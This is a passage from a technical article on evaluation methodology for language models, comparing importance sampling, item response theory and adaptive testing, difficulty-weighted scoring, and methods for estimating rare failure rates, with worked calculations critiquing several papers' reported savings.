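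The savings are much smaller when the benchmark itself is new. Wu and colleagues simulated this case by treating GPQA as if it had no past results and predicting each question's properties from the eight MMLU-Pro questions with the most similar text. The effective sample size was at most 1.32 times that of random sampling. The test did not fully simulate a new benchmark, because it used the full MMLU-Pro records and the results of 443 other models on GPQA to tune the sampling settings. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be expected to beat random sampling without past results or some other useful information.

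### What "up to 95%" compares

Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Select, Label, Evaluate* that they cut annotation by up to 95% and still estimated performance to within 1% of the result on the full test set. They tried eight ways of choosing items on 18 datasets, which covered text classification, summarization and the tagging of words and names. Evaluators for the classification tasks included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

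The 95% matches a result on film reviews, where a stopping rule ended the test after 50 of the 1,000 labels the researchers had budgeted. The size of that saving depends on the budget, which the researchers chose themselves. According to the paper's cost table, random sampling with the same stopping rule cost $2 at two cents a label, or 100 labels. Choosing the items therefore saved 50 labels, and the stopping rule saved the other 900.

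Stopping that early also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The rule is to stop when the weighted and unweighted accuracies of the labelled items differ by less than one percentage point, but two estimates from the same few items can agree and both be wrong. With 50 random reviews and a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 3 points.

In the paper's direct comparison, all the methods, including random sampling, performed similarly. Its new method, which ranks texts by how much the parts of a small attention network disagree, did slightly better when there were few labels. But the selective methods consistently beat random sampling in an experiment that mixed languages with different labelling costs.

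The fiftyfold saving the paper reports on a question-answering dataset, from $500 to $10, has a similar problem. At two cents per label, labeling the dataset's 5,463 items would cost about $109, while labeling the 25,000 film reviews would cost $500, so the paper appears to have swapped the two totals. In any case, labeling 500 randomly chosen items would also cost $10.

Purificato and colleagues reject LURE for a different reason from the one given in the study of written answers. They calculate that if a model gets everything right, LURE can estimate its accuracy at 172% after 450 labels from a pool of 500. The calculation looks wrong because it keeps each item's sampling probability at 1/500, although the probabilities must rise as items leave the pool. With the correct probabilities for uniformly random draws, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exactly 100%. LURE's estimate can exceed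 100% when the draws are uneven, but so can the plain weighted mean that the paper uses instead. In addition, the weighted mean is biased when each item can be drawn only once.

### What each saving requires

Needing fewer labels helps little when a tester's main expense is running the evaluator. That expense can be large. Wu and colleagues cite $9,337 in fees for one evaluation on HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks.

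| Method | What it saves | What the tester needs beforehand | Result compared with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LURE, drawing where surrogate and evaluator disagree | Labels | Both models' predictions for the whole pool, and a few labelled examples | Median squared error 32% lower |
| LURE on a pool that already has labels | Runs of the evaluator | All labels, and the surrogate's predictions | Lower error on three of four tasks, about equal on the fourth |
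| Stratified sampling by semantic entropy | Labels and runs of the evaluator | Ten surrogate answers to every question | 15% to 28% fewer labels |
| Factor model with complete records | Runs of the evaluator and grading | Results of about 2,200 earlier models on the same questions | Effective sample size 4 to 5 times as large, by the paper's measure |
| Factor model on a new benchmark | Runs of the evaluator and grading | Records from another benchmark, and 443 models for tuning | Effective sample size at most 1.32 times as large |

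These results report the number of labels or questions, or the errors they lead to, but not human time. If hard items take an expert longer than easy ones, the saving in hours will be smaller than the saving in labels, and could disappear.

Without past results on the same questions, the better methods save roughly a quarter of the test. An effective sample size of 1.32 times the number of questions means about 24% fewer questions, which is close to the savings from stratified sampling and not far below the 32% for LURE. On a 100-item test, the tester has to set up a surrogate to save about 25 items.

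Plain random sampling is a strong alternative at that size. It uses no predictions, so poor ones can't make it worse, whereas LURE's error in the classification experiments was sometimes well above that of random sampling. A tester who runs only one test may not notice when this happens. A random sample is also easier to reuse. The tester can calculate a different score from it or give the same items to another evaluator without worrying that the selection suited only the first score or evaluator. If past results exist, the tester can still sample at random and use those results as predictions in the estimate, which provided most of the gain in precision in the pool of 1,000.

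## Adaptive tests that measure ability instead of accuracy

Many exams report a candidate's position on a scale instead of the share of questions answered correctly. Two candidates can then answer different questions and still get comparable scores, because the scoring allows for how hard each question was. Several research groups now test language models this way. The sampling rules described earlier are all meant to estimate accuracy on the pool, whereas an adaptive test of ability picks the items that best locate the evaluator on the scale.

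### One scale for evaluators and items

On the scale of item response theory, θ is the evaluator's *ability* and b is the item's position. In the *two-parameter model*, the chance that the evaluator passes the item is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Psychometricians call b the item's difficulty. It is the same for every evaluator, unlike the difficulty p used so far, which is one evaluator's chance of failing, or 1 − P. An evaluator whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of passing. The *discrimination* a sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. The scale has no natural zero, so analysts usually set the average ability of the evaluators used to fit the model to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

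*Fisher information* measures how much an answer narrows down the ability. In this model it is a²P(1−P). It adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. For items with a = 1.5:

| How far the item is too easy (θ − b) | Chance of passing | Information | Items needed for a standard error of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (matched) | 50% | 0.56 | 30 |
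| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 50 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 166 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.02 | 690 |

Items that are too hard lose information at the same rate as items that are too easy. A matched item with a = 3 provides 2.25 units of information, four times as much as one with a = 1.5. But if it is two units too easy, it provides only 0.02, so a sharply discriminating item is useful only over a narrow range of abilities.

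### Running the test

*Computerised adaptive testing* uses these formulas in a loop:

1. Calibrate the items, which means estimating a and b for each one from the results of many earlier evaluators.
2. Start in the middle of the scale, at an ability of 0.
3. Give the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
4. Update the ability estimate from all the answers so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the standard error falls below a chosen limit.

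Here are the first four items of an invented test. The tester starts by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the pool has an item with a = 1.5 at every position.

| Item's position b | Result | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 0.49 | Fail | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 0.13 | Pass | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 0.41 | Pass | 0.65 | 0.57 |

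Each pass leads to a harder item and each failure to an easier one. (Some perception experiments adjust the strength of a stimulus in a similar way.)

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues describe ATLAS, a system they built on this loop. It picks at random among the five most informative items to avoid relying too heavily on one type of question, and it gives between 30 and 500 items. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues always pick the most informative item and stop after a fixed number.

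Each question in the loop depends on the last answer, so a tester can't run all the questions at once, and the test may take longer even with fewer questions. Ling and colleagues add that different models follow different paths through the pool, which makes direct comparison and replication harder. They recommend keeping a complete log of each path.

### From ability back to accuracy

As the estimate of an evaluator's ability settles, the test gives it items that it has about an even chance of passing. An evaluator with an ability of −1 and one with an ability of 2 will both get about 15 out of 30 right. The raw score is therefore almost useless for measuring ability, which has to be inferred from which items each evaluator received. Guessing raises the raw score but doesn't make it more useful. If an evaluator can guess right one time in four, the most informative item is one it passes about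 68% of the time.

To recover pool accuracy, the tester uses the fitted curves to predict the results of the items that the evaluator never saw:

accuracy = (1/N) × [right answers so far + Σ Pⱼ(θ) over the remaining items].

For a = 1.5 and an evaluator of ability 0, the 200 hard items in the pool of 1,000 have b = 0 and the 800 easy ones have b = −1.96. An adaptive test of 30 items uses only hard ones. If the evaluator passes 15 of them, its estimated ability is 0 and its estimated accuracy is (15 + 170 × 0.5 + 800 × 0.95)/1,000 = 86%. The standard error of 0.24 in ability corresponds to about 3.2 percentage points of accuracy. A plain random test would need about 117 items for the same precision.

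This gain holds only if the curves are right for this evaluator. Suppose it fails 10% of the easy items instead of 5%, perhaps because it is careless. Its pool accuracy is then 82%, but the test still gives an estimate of about 86%. Neither more draws nor importance weights can correct this error, as with any test drawn only from hard items. A tester who needs both numbers can draw some of the items with the sampling rules described earlier.

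### What ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking achieved

Li and colleagues calibrated each of five benchmarks on Open LLM Leaderboard results for 3,467 to 4,680 models, and tested several hundred other models. They used a three-parameter model, which adds a parameter for each item's chance of being passed by luck. The next table compares 100 random questions with ATLAS under its strictest stopping rule (a standard error of 0.1). Both errors are average absolute differences from the result on the full question set.

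| Benchmark | Questions ATLAS used | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, random | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
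| ARC (school science) | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

At estimating ability, ATLAS matched or beat the random test on every benchmark with fewer questions. At estimating accuracy, the two performed about equally, except on GSM8K, where ATLAS was clearly worse. The paper's headline saving of up to 90% is relative to running the full benchmark, and any short test would achieve most of it.

The fitted curves also seem to add an error that more questions don't remove. On ARC, a looser stopping rule cut the test from 89 questions to 30, but the accuracy error rose only from 3.2 to 3.4 points. If chance were the main source of error, the error would have risen to about 5.5 points. On WinoGrande, counting right answers among 100 random questions would be off by at most 4.0 points on average, whatever the model's accuracy. The random test in the table had a larger error because the paper converted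 the test's results through the same curves.

The stopping rule also seems to underestimate the error. A standard error of 0.1 corresponds to an average absolute error of about 0.08, but the error in ability was 0.15 or more on three of the five benchmarks. Some tests may have reached the 500-question limit before the standard error fell to 0.1. If not, the models' answers must vary in ways that the curves don't allow for.

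Hofmann and colleagues instead wanted to follow a model during training. They fitted the two-parameter model to results from 102 language models, separately for each of six benchmarks, and then tested saved versions from six training runs. To see where the gains came from, they also chose questions at random and still scored the models by ability.

| Measure (lower is better) | Method | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
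|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in rank from a related benchmark | Random, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Adaptive, ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between successive versions | Random, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random, ability | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Adaptive, ability | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in the first measure came from scoring by ability, which also works with random questions. Adaptive selection mattered more for the second measure, because a steadier score makes small improvements during training easier to see. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) had called item response theory a "false promise" for language models, a criticism this result partly answers. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that two earlier methods with fixed question sets often made scores fluctuate more, but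 found that adapting the questions reduced the fluctuation.

They also found that adaptive tests include fewer questions with wrong answer keys. A random test of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while an adaptive test contained 0.01. Strong models often "fail" a mislabelled question while weaker ones pass it, so its estimated discrimination is low and the adaptive test rarely selects it. Choosing questions simply because models fail them increases the share that are mislabelled.

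The number of questions needed to reach a given precision varied during training. For one model on HellaSwag, it was about 20 early on and over 80 midway through.

### Why ability changes the ranking

Li and colleagues report that 23% of models on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Ten places is a short distance in a list of over 3,000 models, many with almost the same accuracy, so these percentages aren't evidence that the two rankings differ greatly. Ability and accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag.

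Individual models can still differ noticeably. Two models both got 83.3% of WinoGrande right, but one had an estimated ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6. The paper's explanation is that the first did better on harder questions, which also discriminated better. The second property probably matters more. In the two-parameter model, the estimated ability is the θ at which

Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ), summed over all items given = Σ aⱼ, summed over the items passed.

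If two evaluators take the same items, the left side is the same function of θ for both, so their ability estimates can differ only through the discriminations of the items they passed. With equal discriminations, 20 right answers out of 30 give the same estimate whether the evaluator passed the easy items or the hard ones. The three-parameter model used in ATLAS gives a weak evaluator less credit for passing a very hard item, because the pass was probably luck.

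Ability therefore gives more weight to right answers on items that have separated strong evaluators from weak ones in the past. There is some evidence that this measures a real skill. When Li and colleagues split each benchmark into random halves, the rankings from the two halves agreed more closely for ability than for accuracy (0.981 against 0.943 on WinoGrande). Rankings on GSM8K also correlated better with rankings on elementary maths questions from MMLU when they were based on ability (0.74) rather than accuracy (0.50). But ability is defined by a particular statistical model, as *Position* (2025) stresses. Someone who wants to know how often an evaluator will fail still needs accuracy.

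### How far to trust the scale

School exams usually have many test-takers for each question, while language model benchmarks have few models for each question. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting the curves, using results simulated under 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could be too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item estimates and model rankings when there were few models, or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

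The number of models matters because an item's discrimination is hard to estimate precisely from a small sample. By a rough calculation, with 102 models, as in Fluid Benchmarking, the estimated discrimination of a typical item with a = 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.33, even if the models' abilities follow a bell curve and are known exactly. An estimate that is too high by that amount makes the item appear to provide almost 50% more information than it does. Adaptive tests select the items with the highest apparent information, so they tend to pick overestimated ones and then report too small a standard error. Fluid Benchmarking used a fitting method that pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which should reduce the problem.

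A long list of models can provide less information than its length suggests, because many of the models may be closely related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) started with 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found 869 distinct ones, in only 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper considers this harmless for item estimates based on a thousand models. Close relatives that share the same mistakes would be a greater worry in a calibration set of about a hundred. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that asking one model the same question repeatedly adds no independent respondents.

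A single scale also assumes that one ability determines most of the answers, an assumption that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) says analysts need to check carefully. Of the two models described earlier, the first has an 82% chance of passing an algebra question and a 38% chance of passing a law question, and the second has the reverse. Each would pass 60% of a pool split evenly between the subjects. If the adaptive test chooses 20 algebra questions and 10 law questions, the first model passes 67% of them and the second 53%, so the first looks more able. A tester can prevent this by fixing each subject's share of the test, which Li and colleagues recommend for any shortened benchmark.

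More complicated models don't always work better. Hofmann and colleagues found that using one scale per benchmark worked better than using models with several abilities or a single scale for all six benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that their curves had an acceptable or good fit to the data on all five benchmarks, but that the fit was very poor for tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that estimated up to 15 abilities from only 395 models.

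Calibration also becomes outdated as models improve. When Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones, the error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126 and the error in accuracy from 3.2 to 4.4 points. The problem is more serious when a new model is better than all those in the calibration set. Hofmann and colleagues explain that every question no earlier model solved gets the same maximum difficulty. The test quickly moves the new model to these questions but can't rank them by difficulty, so the scale needs regular recalibration.

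### Giving harder items more credit

Some scoring methods drop the curves and simply give more credit for items that other models fail. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, propose a method of this kind, also known as RankLLM. It calculates a competence score for each model and a difficulty score for each question from one another:

competence of a model ∝ Σ (question's difficulty / number of models that solved it), over the questions it solved

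difficulty of a question ∝ Σ (model's competence / number of questions it failed), over the models that failed it.

The calculation starts with equal scores and repeats both steps until the scores stop changing. At each step, it spreads a small fixed share of the total evenly, which ensures the scores settle.

The extra credit can be very large. Suppose 2 of 30 models solve one question and 20 solve another. If both questions had the same difficulty score, each solver of the first would get ten times as much credit, because fewer models share it. The first question also gets a higher difficulty score, since 28 models failed it instead of 10. If all failures counted equally and we ignore the evenly spread share, passing the first question would earn 28 times as much credit as passing the second.

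Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 30 models and 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. Its ranking matched the accuracy ranking on about 92% of model pairs, so roughly 33 of the 435 pairs changed order. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model with 20.2% accuracy, ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which had 30.5%. Qwen2-0.5B had solved 5.5% of the hard questions, and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite had solved 2.4%.

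This reversal could reflect a real strength or luck. Several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a tempting wrong option can make most of the capable models fail a question that a random guesser sometimes gets right. A wrong answer key has the same effect. The method treats such passes as its strongest evidence of competence, whereas item response theory models give them little weight.

The paper's main evidence for the difficulty scores is a comparison with 20 people, who judged which question was harder in 70 pairs. The scores agreed with the majority on 90% of the pairs, compared with 63% for a simple count of failures. This suggests that the scores describe what people find hard, but human difficulty is often a poor guide to what models fail, as the first section showed. The paper also simulated five models with a known "true" ranking and recovered it exactly. But the paper defined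 a model that got five hard and ten medium questions right as better than one that got four hard and eleven medium questions right, so the simulation assumed that hard questions deserve more credit.

A model's score also depends on which other models are used to set the questions' difficulties. When Zhang and colleagues used only large models, 58% of the questions were rated overly easy. When they used only small or only medium-sized models, more than 30% were rated impossible. Removing a random half of the 30 models hardly changed the ranking of the rest, so a large, mixed group gives fairly stable results. But adding a new model can still change an older model's published score, even if the older model's answers stay the same.

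A difficulty-weighted score gives extra weight to questions that other evaluators get wrong, so it can favour an evaluator that makes more mistakes. In the pool of 1,000, suppose one evaluator passes 95% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, while another passes 90% and 60%. The first makes 140 mistakes and the second 160. If each hard item counts five times as much as an easy one, the first scores 70% and the second 73%. The weighted ranking makes sense if a failure on a hard item does about five times as much harm as a failure on an easy one. Without a reason like that, the second evaluator's higher score shows only that it is better at the hard items, which the separate pass rates already show more clearly.

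## Searching for rare failures and estimating their rate

An accuracy of 99.99% leaves one failure in 10,000 items. To measure a rate that small, the tester has to look at the *relative standard error*, the standard error divided by the failure rate. With n random items and a failure rate of μ,

relative standard error = √((1 − μ)/(nμ)).

For a relative standard error of 10% at μ = 0.01%, n must be 0.9999/(0.0001 × 0.1²), or about a million items. The test has to contain about 100 failures, and a failure occurs about once in every 10,000 items.

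A tester who knows where the failures are can do better. Suppose a known 1% of items holds 90% of the failures. The failure rate is then 0.9% among these risky items and about 0.001% among the rest. Under the √p rule, the number of draws for a relative standard error of 10% is

n = [(Σ share × √p)² − μ²] / (0.1² × μ²).

The sum is 0.01 × √0.009 + 0.99 × √0.0000101 = 0.0041, which gives about 168,000 draws, a sixth as many as in the random test. About 39,000 draws go to the risky items and yield about 350 failures. The other 129,000 draws yield one or two failures but account for about three quarters of the remaining variance.

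Without those 129,000 draws, the tester would underestimate the whole pool's failure rate. About 11,000 draws from the risky 1% alone could measure that group's failure rate to the same relative precision, but the estimate for the whole pool would be 0.009%, because a tenth of the failures lie elsewhere.

### The cross-entropy method

Usually nobody knows in advance which items are risky. The *cross-entropy method* learns a sampling distribution from the failures it finds. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to school maths questions generated from templates. One template asks how much fruit a farmer can harvest in a year, and a program fills in the names, the fruit and the numbers. The method works as follows:

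1. Draw a batch of items. In the first round, every value of each variable is equally likely.
2. Run the model and keep only the items it fails.
3. Refit the distribution. For each variable, the new probability of a value is its share among the failures, with each failure counted by its importance weight.
4. Mix the new distribution with the old one. Kim and colleagues used 10% new and 90% old, so that a few chance failures could not change it abruptly.
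5. Repeat steps 1 to 4. Kim and colleagues used ten rounds.
6. Mix in some random draws, take the final sample and weight its failures to estimate the rate.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had trouble with 35 × 43 in the harvest template. Only 150 of the template's 81,000 possible items contain that product. If all failures involve this product and every batch contains some failures, the probability of drawing 35 rises from 11% to 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 11% = 20% after one round, and to 69% after ten. The probability of drawing 43 rises from 1.7% to 66% over the same ten rounds. Items with both numbers then make up 45% of draws, up from 0.19%.

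The method can't learn from a batch without failures. At a failure rate of 0.001%, ten batches of 10,000 items have a 37% chance of containing no failures. Kim and colleagues also refit each variable separately, which is inefficient when there are several kinds of failure. If a model fails on 35 × 43 and 20 × 17, the method would also draw many items with 35 × 17 and 20 × 43, and most of those draws would be wasted.

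### Results on language models

Kim and colleagues tested three fairly small models on nine templates with about 100,000 items each. They asked each question several times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied. The table shows five of the templates with 16 votes per item. Each cell gives the estimated failure rate, followed by the saving, which is how many times more draws random sampling would need for an equally narrow confidence interval.

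| Template | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish lengths | 0.061%, 16× | 0.025%, 3.8× | 0.033%, 5.3× |
| Dice | 7.2%, 1.9× | 2.6%, 2.7× | 0.34%, 11× |
| Popcorn | 4.5%, 1.2× | 0.37%, 1.9× | 2.6%, 1.0× |
| Fruit harvest | 0.31%, 17× | no failures seen | 0.095%, 156× |
| Juggling balls | 0.11%, 11× | 0.052%, 2.8× | no failures seen |

On the fish template, all three models are more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. The models' ranking changes between templates, so a low failure rate on one kind of question is weak evidence of a low rate on another. The relative standard errors were mostly around 1%, which took about a million draws in the largest cases.

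The paper's headline saving of 156× is far above the median of 4.4× across the 17 combinations of model and template with failures at 16 votes. The large saving comes from Gemini's errors on a single multiplication and depends on the number of votes. With 4 votes per item, Gemini failed the harvest template 0.87% of the time and the method saved almost nothing (1.06×). More votes remove random slips and leave the errors the model repeats, which are easier to learn. Someone whose users ask each question once needs the failure rate for single answers, where Kim and colleagues acknowledge the method may work less well.

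The savings are somewhat overstated for other reasons too. Kim and colleagues count a draw as one inference however many votes it takes, so a million draws with 16 votes each require 16 million answers. They calculated savings only for settings in which 98 to 100 of 100 repeated confidence intervals contained the true rate, but a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't rule out bad settings this way. They also simulated the draws from stored answers, 16 to 40 for each item. With only 100,000 possible items, a tester could run them all and then repeat those that failed, so the method is more useful when there are far too many items to run.

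Five-nines reliability means a failure rate of 0.001%. The lowest rate Kim and colleagues measured was 0.017%. For combinations without failures, they give an upper limit of 0.00053%, but they treat a million draws from the stored answers as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

A search that stops at the first failure proves that the model can fail, but doesn't show how often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared finding a failure with estimating the failure rate. They tested agents trained to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated humanoid standing, and counted a failure when the car hit a wall or the humanoid fell.

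The humanoid agent failed only about once in 110,000 runs, too rarely to train a predictor on its own failures. The DeepMind researchers therefore trained one on earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. To search for failures, they generated many starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting positions by the √p rule and weighted the results. The table gives their typical results, measured in runs of the agent.

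| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Rate within a factor of 3, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Rate within a factor of 3, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor made the search about 3,100 times faster and the estimate only 34 times faster. A search needs only one failure of any kind, so the ideal strategy is to keep running the riskiest starting position. An estimate has to include every kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs. Treating the search result of one failure in 33 runs as the failure rate would give 3%, over 3,000 times the true rate.

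Learning from weaker versions works only if they fail in similar ways to the final one. If the tester has a graded score instead of a pass or a fail, they can also use *subset simulation*. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses this method to write a small probability as a product of larger ones, such as a failure rate of 0.01% as 10% × 10% × 10% × 10%. The tester first finds the score that the worst 10% of items reach, then generates more items at least that bad, finds the worst 10% of those, and so on. If the items at each stage were independent, four stages of 3,600 items each would give a relative standard error of about 10%. Random sampling would need about a million items for the same precision. In practice, each stage creates new items by altering earlier ones, so the items aren't independent and the saving is smaller.

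Some rare failures depend on chance in the model's answer rather than on the question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed question. It samples answers from a second model and weights each by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses no second model. It repeatedly shifts sampling toward unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Both methods estimate a rate for one question, so a tester who wants the rate across all questions must also sample questions.

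### Pursuing both aims in one test

In *operational testing*, software engineers test a system on the inputs it would receive in normal use. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) points out that such a test reveals few mistakes, so engineers may need a separate test to find them. The paper proposes a sampler, DeepEST, that concentrates on uncertain items, draws others at random and corrects the estimate.

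Two later studies counted the failures found and measured the error of the accuracy estimate. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) tested image classifiers and steering models. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) tested DistilBERT, a small language model that labels reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the average number of failures found in 200 draws for three classifiers of handwritten digits and for DistilBERT on 50,000 film reviews. All the methods except random sampling used the model's own confidence.

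| Sampling method | Failures, digits | Failures, reviews | Accuracy estimate compared with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 21.9 | |
| Groups, next draw where it cuts variance most | 28.2 | 22.9 | About the same |
| Groups, Neyman allocation | 38.4 | 79.2 | About the same on digits, much worse on reviews |
| In proportion to one minus confidence | 69.8 | 78.8 | About the same on digits, slightly worse on reviews |
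| DeepEST | 80.5 | 76.4 | Worse on digits, slightly worse on reviews |

Sampling items in proportion to one minus confidence looks like the best compromise. It found roughly four to five times as many failures as random sampling with little loss of precision, which is close to what we would expect from the earlier calculation for the proportional rule. DeepEST found even more failures on the digits, but its estimates were worse.

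The result for Neyman allocation is surprising because earlier calculations and experiments favoured it. But the researchers allocated draws by the spread of the confidence scores in each group, not the spread of right and wrong answers. A group in which the model is always very confident has almost no spread in its scores, so it gets very few draws even if some of the answers are wrong. This probably explains the poor estimates for DistilBERT.

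Its results on a smaller set of 1,821 sentences support this explanation. DistilBERT got about 141 of them wrong. Neyman allocation found 70 failures in 200 draws but only 75 in 800, while 800 random draws found 60. Neyman allocation seems to have quickly used up the sentences DistilBERT was uncertain about and rarely reached those it got wrong with high confidence.

On the same sentences, the proportional method reportedly found 350 failures in 800 draws, more than the model made in total. The method can draw a sentence more than once, so the count must include repeats. A tester who wants new examples of mistakes should count distinct failures, especially in a small pool.

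Guerriero and colleagues also saw confident mistakes distort the estimates of a two-stage method. The method chose a group of items by its total uncertainty, then picked an item from that group at random. In three cases, its error was larger with 800 items than with 50.

### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

A learned sampler concentrates on the kinds of failure it has already found. If it has missed another kind, its estimate of the failure rate can be far too low even when the reported uncertainty is small. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang et al., 2020) proves this for a simple case with one normally distributed input.

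Suppose a system's input is normally distributed, and the system fails whenever the input is at least three standard deviations above or below average. Each side has a probability of 0.135%, so the true failure rate is 0.27%. A tester who has found only the high failures shifts the sampling distribution up by three standard deviations. Half of the draws are now high failures, and only about one in a billion is a low failure. With 10,000 draws, the tester will almost certainly get an estimate near 0.135%, with a reported relative standard error of about 2%. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because a low failure would have a weight of over 700,000, but only about one in 100,000 such tests would include one.

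Repeating the final sample does not reveal the mistake, because each repetition misses the same failures. Arief and colleagues list the cross-entropy method and subset simulation among the methods prone to this mistake. Running the learning process from different starting points may reveal other kinds of failure, but every run could miss the same one.

Uniform mixing and slow refitting, which Kim and colleagues used in their experiments, reduce the danger. Suppose the harvest template also has failures on 20 × 17, at an overall rate of 0.001%, and none turns up during the ten rounds. If a tenth of the final draws are random, the sampler still draws these items at about a fifth of their original frequency. A million draws would then include about two such failures, but a final sample of 10,000 would miss them 98% of the time.

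The most direct way to check the estimate is to draw a separate random sample. If the learned sampler's estimated failure rate is 0.01%, 200,000 random items should contain about 20 failures, give or take 4 or 5. Finding 40 would show that the sampler has missed some failures. The tester can also use the random draws that uniform mixing adds to the final sample for this check, if they recorded which draws those were.

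The tester should also look at what kinds of failure the random sample contains. Even one failure of a kind that the sampler hardly ever draws is a warning, even if the total looks normal. Looking for such missed failures takes fewer items than comparing rates. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs a number of random items equal to about three divided by the rate of missed failures. That is 30,000 items if missed failures are as common as the failures already found (0.01% of items), and 300,000 if they are a tenth as common. Many missed failures could therefore remain even if a check of 30,000 items finds none, but this check uses far fewer items than the million needed to estimate the rate by random sampling alone.

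Uesato and colleagues suggest running the random and learned estimates side by side. If the random test finds several failures, the tester uses the random estimate. Otherwise, the tester uses the learned one. This takes at most about twice as many runs as random sampling alone. But when the random test finds nothing, the learned estimate still depends on the predictor having covered every important kind of failure.

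Arief and colleagues estimate a safer upper limit on the failure rate instead of the exact rate. They train a classifier to mark a region that contains every failure, along with some passing cases, and then estimate the probability of the whole region by sampling around each of its separate parts. A poor classifier makes the limit too high instead of hiding failures. This guarantee holds only if making an input more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. That assumption can be reasonable for a physical quantity such as speed, but the words of a prompt can't be ordered from less to more extreme.

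## Testing people on hard cases

Importance weights work only if an evaluator's answer to an item doesn't depend on the other items in the test. The formulas use the same loss Lᵢ for item i whether it comes up in a random test or in one full of hard cases. A language model meets this condition if it gets each question in a fresh conversation, but it may not if it grades twenty essays in one prompt, because it can compare them. People often don't meet it, because they remember earlier items and form expectations about the next one.

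Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of flawed reports on a test where half the reports are flawed, but only 70% in daily work, where 1% are flawed. Reweighting the test results can't produce the 70% figure. It can reduce the flawed reports' share of the total from 50% to 1%, but the catch rate among them stays at 90%.

*Signal detection theory* shows how this can happen without any loss of skill. It separates a person's *sensitivity* d′, which is how well they can tell flawed cases from sound ones, from their *criterion* k, which is how much evidence they need before they report a flaw. In the standard model, the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of case, and the curve for flawed cases lies d′ standard deviations higher. Then

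catch rate = Φ(d′ − k) and false alarm rate = Φ(−k),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

If the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the sound reports in the test, k is 1.28 and d′ is 2.56. For the catch rate to fall to 70% with the same d′, k has to rise to 2.04, which lowers the false alarm rate to 2%. Here is what this means for 10,000 reports with 100 flaws:

| | Reweighted test | Daily work |
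|---|---|---|
| Flaws missed | 10 | 30 |
| Sound reports wrongly flagged | 990 | about 205 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 97.7% |

The reweighted test underestimates the reviewer's accuracy by almost 8 points. It also underestimates the number of missed flaws by a factor of three, which makes the reviewer look better rather than worse.

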